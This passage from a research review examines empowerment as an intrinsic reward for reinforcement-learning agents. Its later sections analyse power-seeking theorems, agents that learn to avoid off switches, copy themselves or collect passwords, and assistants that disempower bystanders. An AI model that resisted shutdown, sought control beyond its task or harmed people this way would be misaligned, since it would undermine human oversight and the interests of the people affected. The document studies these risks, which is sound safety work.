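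Over one step, the corridor offers four outcomes (2 bits), while the middle of the pit offers five (2.32 bits). The hall offers no more than the pit and takes longer to reach, so an agent maximising one-step empowerment drops into the pit. Over 30 steps, the pit still offers only nine outcomes (3.17 bits), while the corridor offers more than 100 (at least 6.7 bits), so an agent maximising 30-step empowerment stays out.

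Sensors affect how finely an agent distinguishes outcomes. Suppose the sensor on the 5 by 5 board reports the exact cell in the three left-hand columns but only "right" in the other two. Over two steps, the agent can produce 10 different readings from the centre and 12 from the cell to its left, so it will wait off-centre. A neural network that represents some parts of the world in more detail than others would have the same effect, and the designers might not notice. Zhou and colleagues call this a "frame-of-reference" problem, in which an agent that maximises control over states defined by someone else may specialise in the quirks of that definition.

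Finally, an agent can learn to control only what its training environment contains. In *Changing the Environment based on Intrinsic Motivation* (2013), an agent in a three-dimensional grid could pick up one block at a time and put it down elsewhere. When blocks filled the lower half of the world, an agent seeking 15-step empowerment built stair-like structures. The same reward could not have produced stairs in an empty world. The starting layout matters too. In Ji and colleagues' robot-arm environment, three cubes always started in a corner, and the gripper learned to get behind them, presumably because it could knock them into the open from there. If the cubes had started in the middle of the area, that side would have had no such advantage.

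### Is this a reward in another form?

In an extreme case, choosing what the agent's control is measured over clearly amounts to specifying a task reward. Suppose the 5 by 5 board also has a lamp, and the agent has two extra actions, "on" and "off", that work only in the top right-hand corner. If the designers measure one-step control over the lamp alone, the agent receives 1 bit in that corner and nothing anywhere else, which is identical to a task reward of 1 for standing there.

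Empowerment assigns each state a number that depends on the variables, actions and horizon designers choose. Someone who chooses the ball's position because football is about the ball has already specified what matters, and is guessing that future tasks will depend on it. If those tasks depend on the ant's pose instead, control over the ball may be useless.

Human judgement also enters through evaluation. Ji and colleagues tracked distances and achievements that were not part of the reward, and used these to help judge which version of the algorithm worked.

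However, choosing variables gives the agent far less information than writing a task reward. There are 861 ways to pick two measurements out of 42, so the choice provides less than 10 bits, and it doesn't specify where the ball should go. One set of ball-kicking skills could serve tasks that target any of the arena's 576 squares, whereas the designer would otherwise have to specify each target in a reward. The designer also has less to get wrong, because they don't have to balance a bonus for speed against a penalty for falling over.

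I would not call the choice of variables free of reward specification, but it is a much looser kind. 

Designers still specify what the agent should be able to influence, but not which outcome is better. In the lamp example, the choice of variable can lead the agent to the switch, but it doesn't determine whether the lamp should be on. The reusability of this looser kind of specification has been argued but not yet shown, because Ji and colleagues trained a new agent for each set of variables and did not then give any of those agents a series of tasks.

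### Learning what can be controlled

Perhaps an agent can learn the right variables if people can't be relied on to pick them. *INFOrmation Prioritization through EmPOWERment in Visual Model-Based RL* (2022) trained a world model on images with distracting content and prioritized whatever the agent's actions affected. Its agent also received a task reward and needed less experience than one that relied on the task reward alone.

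*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* provides a theory for the case without a task reward. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach divide the state into three parts:

- The controllable part depends on the agent's actions, such as a robot's position.
- The relevant but uncontrollable part affects what the actions do, such as wind.
- The irrelevant part does neither, such as flickering lights.

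The researchers prove that at least one empowerment-maximising set of skills ignores the irrelevant part. The lights' final state carries no information about which skill the robot used, so it adds nothing to the mutual information. Reacting to the lights doesn't help either, because for any policy that reacts to them, another ignores them and visits the same controllable states equally often. Other optimal skills may still react to the lights, so the researchers also assume that the agent uses the simplest of the equivalent policies and representations.

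The representations come from the network that takes a starting state and a later state and predicts which skill the agent used. It can learn a different representation for each state. The forward representation groups starting states that offer the same futures, while the backward representation groups later states that the agent reaches in the same ways. If a door is open or locked at random, the spot beside it has one backward representation, because the same behaviour leads there in both cases, but two forward representations, because the agent can go through only when the door is open. In a small example, forcing the two kinds of representation to match reduced empowerment from 1 bit to zero.

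An agent also needs to keep all the relevant information. The researchers prove that it can fail to do so, even with both representations together. The backward representation is guaranteed to keep all of this information if the relevant part of the world is deterministic and, for any two outcomes, there is a state from which the agent can reach both in the same fixed number of steps.

The experiments added random numbers to observations from a maze and a four-legged robot, and a patch of random pixels to images of a kitchen. They then trained METRA's skills and measured how much its map changed with each input. Real features caused at least about 1,000 times as much variance in the map as noise did, so the typical changes they caused were at least about 30 times larger. In all three environments, agents that learned a task from the frozen map did much better than agents that learned from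 the raw, noisy observations. The map was also insensitive to kinds of noise that were absent from training.

This means designers don't have to list the distractions. But all the noise was outside the agent's control, and the theory covers only worlds that the agent can observe fully. An ant also controls its own legs as well as the ball, and a player in the survival game can affect both its health and its inventory. A representation that keeps everything controllable includes all of these, so designers must still choose between them, as Ji and colleagues had to.

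### Learning what is worth representing

Representational empowerment instead measures an agent's control over its own knowledge. In the 2025 proposal by Zhou and colleagues, a "curator" maintains a library of reusable programs and an "executor" uses it to solve tasks. For an agent that learns melodies, the curator might merge "move up" and "move down" into one program with a direction setting, or combine "arpeggio" with "repeat". A single program that could generate any melody would score badly if small edits changed its output unpredictably. However, a new program can enter the library only if it has already helped with a task, so the tasks people set still influence what the agent keeps.

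*What Is Worth Representing?* tests the idea. In the first experiment, 70 people investigated how flasks affected one another's temperature, colour and weight. They could observe the results at coarse, medium or fine resolution, but finer observations were noisier. Medium was usually enough for the goals they later had to achieve. People chose medium 43% of the time overall, and the share rose from 35% in early tasks to 46% in later ones. Representational empowerment best predicted which resolution people chose, while ordinary empowerment best predicted which flask and property they chose to change. People who used medium more also tended to achieve more goals, but the correlation was weak ($r=0.24$).

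The researchers then gave simulated agents the same kind of problem. The score below is F1, which is 1 if an agent reports all the true causal links and no false ones.

| How the agent chose resolution and intervention | F1 on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Representational empowerment for resolution, ordinary empowerment for intervention | 0.70 |
| Representational empowerment for both | 0.59 |
| Information gain for both | 0.38 |
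| Random | 0.37 |
| Ordinary empowerment for both | 0.12 |

Ordinary empowerment did worst because it always favoured the finest resolution, which had more outcomes to count. Replacing the rule for choosing a resolution lowered the best agent's score to about 0.4, but choosing interventions at random lowered it only to 0.51. How the agent represented the world therefore mattered more here than how it experimented.

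In the last experiment, a language model proposed concepts and actions for two kinds of grid game, and the curator kept those that let the agent achieve more test goals. On new levels, the agent succeeded 47% of the time in one game and 48% in the other, compared with 3% and 6% for a version that kept every reliable proposal. These figures come from three random seeds, and the researchers treat them as preliminary.

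Representational empowerment replaces the choice of which variables to control with a choice of test goals, even if a language model makes that choice. These goals are the method's weak point. One new level required the agent to put certain objects next to each other, and every method succeeded less than 15% of the time. The language model had never proposed a goal about the relation between two objects, so the concept "next to" could not be added to the library.

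### Adding human judgement to skill discovery

Other researchers accept that people will have to guide skill discovery, and try to make that guidance easy to provide. Most of their methods reward an agent less for distinctive behaviour if people would find that behaviour useless or dangerous.

In an early version described in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025), users defined safety constraints, and a separate network learned to predict violations and steer the skills away from them. The 2025 method instead learns from people's preferences between behaviours and applies them to a skill's whole trajectory, not just its goal.

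Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLIE*, use a few labels. A teacher marks short stretches of behaviour as good, neutral or bad, usually 40 stretches of 20 steps each. Nearby states on METRA's map are usually about equally desirable. COLLIE can therefore estimate a weight $w(s)$ between 0 and 2 for any state from the nearest labelled states, and it multiplies METRA's reward by that weight:

$$r=w(s)\,(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^{\top}z.$$

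The next table gives the number of safe squares that a simulated ant's skills visited minus the number of unsafe ones, averaged over five seeds. The last column uses weights the researchers wrote by hand.

| What the ant should do | METRA | COLLIE | Hand-written weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the north | −1,426 | 1,333 | 1,381 |
| Stay within a limited area | −1,247 | 362 | 621 |
| Avoid a hole | 1,179 | 1,149 | 1,296 |

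Forty labels greatly improved results in two of the tasks but not in the third, where METRA already did well. With 10 labels, the score for staying in the north fell to 801 and varied widely between seeds. The guidance didn't make every skill safe. In a later test with penalties for leaving the limited area, COLLIE's skills averaged −913, compared with 210 for DIAYN's, which barely moved. The weight is never negative, so the agent earns little for entering a bad region but isn't penalised. The teacher was a program that applied the researchers' rules, although COLLIE still performed well when they added errors near the boundaries.

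*Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) asks people to label an agent's behaviour by type, such as running or jumping, or to mark it as irrelevant. This scales better than asking which of two behaviours someone prefers, because as the number of types grows, each comparison is less likely to be informative about any one of them. Skills learned from the labels generally gave better results on later tasks than skills learned without guidance. But the researchers defined the relevant behaviours as those same tasks and used the task rewards to simulate the labels, which effectively gave the agents information about the tasks in advance. In a small test with human labels, the researchers provided 400 labels themselves in about 20 minutes. The resulting skills looked similar to those learned from simulated labels, although the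 human and simulated labels disagreed 30% of the time.

Language models can provide the judgement instead. In *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT or Claude to write a function that scores a state as 1 if it is desirable and 0 if not. For a simulated cheetah, the function checked whether the body had tilted by more than 90 degrees. When the agent had only images, they used a vision-language model to check whether each one looked more like "agent stands normally" or "agent flips over". METRA's cheetah flipped over in more than 70% of episodes, whereas the guided one rarely did. A hand-written score worked better for keeping robots out of a forbidden area, which is easy to define. But their hand-written score for running without flipping produced a cheetah that hardly learned to move in different directions.

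Demonstrations help most when a body has many joints. In *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025) worked with a humanoid that has 69 action dimensions. The skills METRA learned for this body were random movements of the arms, legs and head, which are easy to tell apart but of little use. The researchers first assigned each of 20 recorded human motions its own direction in the space of skill codes. The humanoid learned to imitate a recording when given a matching code, and codes in between produced new variations on walking, running, sidestepping and punching.

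None of these studies trained a second policy to seek states with high empowerment. SEE can in principle use any skill-learning method, so designers could combine it with the methods in these studies. A state would then score highly if it gave the agent many approved options. Labels could also specify preferences that a choice of variables can't, such as full health over low health. However, the score would no longer measure control in bits, and the pre-training reward would contain explicit human judgements about which outcomes are good.

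## Is it safe to train an agent to seek control?

The agents pre-trained on empowerment so far are too limited to do serious harm, but nobody knows whether the method would be safe for a much more capable agent. Many safety researchers fear that training will have the unwanted side effect of making advanced AI systems seek power as a means to whatever goals they have. Empowerment pre-training is worrying because it rewards control directly, before the agent has any task that the control could serve.

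An agent can gain control in this technical sense harmlessly, for example by standing in the middle of a board. But the formula doesn't distinguish harmless control from harmful control. In a world with money and an off switch, an agent would usually have more empowerment if it had more money and nobody could switch it off.

### Most rewards favour keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the fear into theorems. They define an agent's POWER as its ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by averaging over possible reward functions $R$:

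$$\text{POWER}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the total discounted reward that the best policy for $R$ collects starting from state $s$. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for already being in $s$, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Ji and her colleagues proved that empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward after adaptation. POWER is close to this average reward, so their theorem in favour of seeking empowerment is also, roughly, a theorem about how much power an empowered agent has.

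The two measures can still disagree. Suppose an agent picks one of two starters and then one of two desserts, and its sensor registers only the current dish. One restaurant allows any combination, while another serves a fixed dessert with each starter. In both restaurants the agent can reach two outcomes after one step and two after two steps, so its empowerment is 1 bit at either horizon. But POWER is higher in the first restaurant, because the agent can have the best starter with the best dessert. If each dish is worth between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, the best meal is worth 1.33 on average in the first restaurant and 1.23 in the second. Turner and colleagues use a similar example to argue that POWER is the better measure, though they add that empowerment could count whole paths instead of single states.

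To say what "most" reward functions favour, they take any reward function and shuffle which states get which rewards. Suppose the 5 by 5 board also has an off state, which the agent can enter but never leave. A perfectly patient agent cares only about where it ends up, so it does best by going to whichever of the 26 states has the highest reward and staying there. Only one shuffle in 26 gives the off state the highest reward, and in the rest the agent does best by staying on.

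More generally, suppose the futures available after one action include a copy of the futures available after another. Under some further conditions, the action with more options is optimal for at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among states as the action with fewer. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of others within reach. For most reward functions, including those unrelated to the game's usual score, it is therefore optimal for a patient agent to avoid dying immediately.

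These theorems cover optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. The researchers point out that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

An optimal agent does not always seek POWER. Suppose there are three end states with random rewards. One road leads straight to two of them. Another leads to a crossroads from which the agent can reach all three, but this route to the first two is longer. The crossroads has more POWER, 0.75 compared with 0.67, because the best of three random rewards is higher on average than the best of two. But going there is optimal only a third of the time, when the third end state has the highest reward. An agent trained on empowerment would go to the crossroads every time if its horizon was long enough.

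### Does a preference for options lead to catastrophe?

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, accepts the mathematics but denies that it supports fears of an AI takeover. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An argument that AI threatens humanity would have to show that agents want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it. The theorems show only that keeping options open tends to be optimal.

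He also objects to counting shuffles, since designers don't choose rewards at random. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most shuffles of the correct moral values would favour something other than helping, but that is no reason to expect a reasonably moral person to attack her.

His most inventive objection replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. The agent might count sheep there, with a different state for each number of sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, which would offer a simple way to make agents harmless. Rejecting this conclusion because a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same means giving up the counting argument that made shutdown look unattractive.

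Thorstad was writing about agents in general, and some of his objections are weaker when applied to empowerment pre-training. The point about designers is much weaker, because here the designers deliberately reward control. The bank-robbery reply is also weaker, because it depends on the agent having other values that hold it back, and an agent trained only on empowerment has not been rewarded for anything else. It may acquire other values during fine-tuning, but only if the task reward teaches them.

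Dreamland, however, would work unusually well on such an agent. If it had 100 states and the agent could move between any two of them in one step, the agent's one-step empowerment there would be $\log_2 100 \approx 6.64$ bits, more than in any cell of the 5 by 5 board. The agent would enter and stay, as it would with the remote-controlled television. This makes the agent easy to distract in a small world, but also useless until someone changes its reward.

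Seeking options is not enough to cause a catastrophe, however an agent came to seek them. A policy that has learned to move to the centre of a board, for example, has learned nothing about people or how to overpower them.

### Power for its own sake

The theorems are about agents for which power is a means to some other end. Alex Turner, their lead author, now also worries that ordinary training could make power an end in itself.

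Turner argues that people want AI systems to complete tasks reliably, and many tasks involve acquiring something, such as money or computing time. Each time a system acquires what it needs and succeeds, training strengthens whatever inside the system produced those actions, which may include a general tendency to acquire power, even for the system itself. In a mild case, an agent might always reserve a bit more computing time than it needs. In a serious case, it might copy itself to another machine and reason that this would help it serve its user. Neither case requires a long-term plan to take over. Turner compares this to sycophancy, where systems that people reward for pleasing answers may learn to flatter.

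Developers might not be able to train away an agent's tendency to seek control by judging results. In the hallway grid that Ji and her colleagues used, the agent needs a key to enter the areas on either side. If the task is to reach a goal in one of those areas, an agent that values only the goal will fetch the key, and so will an agent that values having keys. Both reach the goal and get the same reward. Checking each step doesn't help either, because both agents take the same steps. Turner therefore suggests looking for feedback that depends on a model's internal activity.

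This is a hypothesis with some loose predictions. One is that AI agents will be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals. Its least certain step is that rewarding useful acquisitions creates a taste for acquisition in general. Empowerment pre-training doesn't need that step, because it rewards only control during the first phase.

### Would the tendency survive fine-tuning?

There seems to be no direct evidence. Schneider and his colleagues didn't report whether their agents still preferred well-connected places after fine-tuning. Neither Ji's group nor Keller's group fine-tuned a policy that had learned to seek control.

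Some of the pre-trained behaviour must persist into fine-tuning for a while, or keeping the policy would bring no benefit. How much remains at the end probably depends on the tasks.

A goal behind one of the hallway's locked doors would reinforce the habit of fetching the key. A goal in the hallway itself would discourage the habit, because fetching the key would be a detour, though perhaps only weakly. With $\gamma=0.99$, a four-step detour lowers the discounted reward for reaching the goal by only about 4%. If the key never appears during fine-tuning, the task reward doesn't directly train what the agent does with keys. That behaviour might still change, in either direction, because all situations share one network.

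An agent that encounters an off switch during pre-training will learn to avoid being switched off, because it has zero empowerment when it is off. It also usually can't complete its task while off, so most task rewards would strengthen this tendency unless designers explicitly reward the agent for letting people switch it off.

Researchers could use a gridworld, which takes little compute, to test whether empowerment pre-training makes an agent seek control that its task doesn't require. They could train one agent from scratch and another with pre-training until both do equally well on the same tasks. They could then put both agents where a key or an off switch makes no difference to the task, and count how often each one takes the key or avoids the switch. If the agents behaved alike, that would be some reassurance, though the result might not hold for a language model.

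### Penalising changes in control

Attainable utility preservation (Turner et al., 2020) does nearly the opposite of empowerment pre-training. The agent has a task reward, but it receives a penalty if an action changes its ability to achieve a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, describe the method as an impact measure, which keeps an agent cautious by penalising departures from a baseline.

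In the hallway, empowerment pre-training would reward the agent for taking the key, because the key makes many new places reachable. Attainable utility preservation would penalise taking it if reaching those places was among the other goals, so the agent would fetch the key only if the task's reward outweighed the penalty. The two methods don't measure quite the same thing, since attainable utility preservation needs a list of goals and empowerment doesn't. But designers can use either to measure and adjust an agent's general ability to get things done, and only empowerment pre-training encourages the agent to increase that ability.

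Designers could in principle reward control during pre-training and penalise further gains in control during fine-tuning. The penalty might stop the agent from gaining control that its task doesn't require. It could also cancel some of the benefit of pre-training, because it discourages the behaviour the agent has just learned.

### Small worlds and narrow variables

A more practical defence is that designers choose which variables the agent is trained to control. If they leave out people and off switches, the agent has no direct reason to control them.

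An agent trained to seek control may have an indirect reason to resist being switched off. SEE's agents learned to fight off enemies in a survival game, although health was not one of the variables they were trained to control. Death ends their control over the inventory, and an off switch would too.

For now, the small scale of this work is a better reason to think it is safe. Even SEE needed a huge amount of experience to learn the early part of a simple game. This would stop being reassuring if the methods improved.

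Language-model agents deserve particular attention because they can already act on the internet. In Song and colleagues' login test, entering an administrator's valid login details raised the estimate of empowerment. An agent trained to raise that estimate would have a reason to collect passwords, even without a task that required them.

### Self-empowerment as a stage of development

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, accepts that a selfish drive for empowerment would be dangerous in a finished system, but thinks it could be a useful stage in training. In his proposal, an agent first learns by seeking its own empowerment, much as he believes infants do, and builds a model of the world that includes people and what they want. Training then gradually replaces this goal with that of empowering others, so that the agent is altruistic by the time training ends.

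The replacement is difficult because an agent learns its concept of another person's interests, so programmers can't know in advance where in the network it will be. Cannell suggests a solution based on how he thinks the brain handles the same problem. A crude built-in detector for facial expressions or tone of voice tends to respond at the same moments as the learned concept. This correlation shows which part of the network holds the concept, and training can then attach the agent's motivation to it. Researchers could also look for the concept with interpretability tools, which help them examine what a network has learned.

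Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, considers the overall plan plausible and works on related problems. He is less optimistic about getting the replacement right, because he expects that the trained system's goal would not be exactly human empowerment. He would therefore judge a plan by the goal the system actually ends up with.

He also doubts that human empowerment is the right target. People want power in order to get other things, such as friendship, fun and beauty. An AI that maximised people's empowerment would have them keep accumulating options and never use them. It might even change people so that they no longer wanted to use them.

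Critics pointed to a small example of this in a lunar-landing game, where an AI copilot helped a pilot land a spacecraft and was rewarded partly for the pilot's empowerment. When empowerment had too much weight in the reward, the copilot kept the craft hovering, because landing reduces the pilot's options. Cannell replied that the game was too short to show the real effect, and that a copilot that maximised empowerment would land safely if fuel were limited and the pilot had years of work to do after landing.

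Cannell's general answer is that over a long enough period, maximising someone's empowerment amounts to maximising their ability to get whatever they value. For the short term, he suggested that the AI could use a learned model of what people want, or maximise their empowerment up to a fixed date and be indifferent to how they used it afterwards. Byrnes agreed that a fixed date would avoid this particular problem. Cannell added that any workable plan needs a conservative definition of humanity, to stop an AI from changing people too much.

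The theorems on adaptation don't fully support the claim about long periods, because they allow an agent to have a lot of empowerment and gain nothing from it. In a similar example from Byrnes, an AI prepares 10,000 possible futures and chooses one based on how many times a person blinks in the next hour. Mathematically, the person could have up to 13.3 bits of control over the future. But they have no control in the everyday sense unless someone has told them about the arrangement, and even then they may not want the responsibility.

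Byrnes and Cannell argued mostly about the altruistic stage, but the selfish stage is also risky. The agent has to understand people well before training can redirect it towards their interests, so it will already be fairly capable while it is still seeking control for itself. If training then failed to replace this motivation, as Cannell intends, the result would be a capable agent that still seeks control for itself. Cannell would test the process in simulations first, which seems sensible, but the agent would eventually have to go through it in the real world, where the built-in detectors might not work as well.

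Byrnes and Cannell also disagree about whether children are a precedent for this kind of training. Byrnes argues that infants can't work out which actions will empower them, and that people instead have many simpler drives, such as a fear of heights, that usually help them stay capable. Cannell thinks most of these drives come from one general drive to control whatever matters in the environment. If Byrnes is right, childhood is poor evidence that rewarding empowerment itself is a safe or natural way to begin training an agent.

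### Empowering people instead

Several researchers reward an AI system only for increasing human control, without first training it to increase its own. Like empowerment pre-training, this doesn't require specifying a task. The system can help someone without being told what they want if it can make most things easier for them.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, rewarded an assistant for increasing the mutual information between a person's actions and later states. They tested it with simulated people in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. In the most cramped of three kitchens, teams with this assistant scored 91 points on average, compared with 69 for an assistant that acted at random and 39 for one that tried to infer the person's reward. The researchers warn that empowerment can conflict with what people want. For example,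 having a child limits where a family can go on holiday, but an assistant shouldn't try to stop people from having children.

Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to language models. Their coding assistant learns to write the parts it can confidently predict any person would write, and leaves the important decisions to the user. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time.

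Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, replace mutual information with a measure based on goals. If $V(g)$ is the probability that a person would achieve goal $g$ if they tried, their power is

$$W=\log_2\sum_g V(g)^2.$$

The measure of a person's power gives more weight to reliable options. Two goals that the person can achieve with certainty give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give 0 bits. In a small grid, a robot trained to increase a person's power fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the way in all five runs, without knowing where the person wanted to go.

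In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham extend the measure to many people and give extra weight to those with the least power. They find that a robot with this objective would usually leave a pause button working but disable a button that destroyed it. A robot that believes it is useful would expect its destruction to permanently reduce the power of the people it helps. Heitzig and Potham also expect that such a robot might gain more power than the people it serves, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. Changing whose empowerment counts therefore doesn't remove an agent's reasons to protect itself or become more powerful.

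An assistant can also help one person at another's expense. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to maximise one user's empowerment in random 5 by 5 grids that also contained a bystander. They tested four types of assistant in 100 layouts each. The bystander had less empowerment than with a randomly acting assistant in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on the type. In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal, then stood on it for the rest of the episode. The assistant had no information about the bystander's goals and no reward for getting in the way.

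Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the combined empowerment of the user and the bystander. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user achieved less under this objective.

An agent that seeks its own empowerment could reduce people's empowerment. With a long horizon, it would tend to wait in a doorway between two large rooms. If the rooms are the same size and a person is in one of them, the agent would roughly halve the number of cells the person can reach, reducing their empowerment by about 1 bit.
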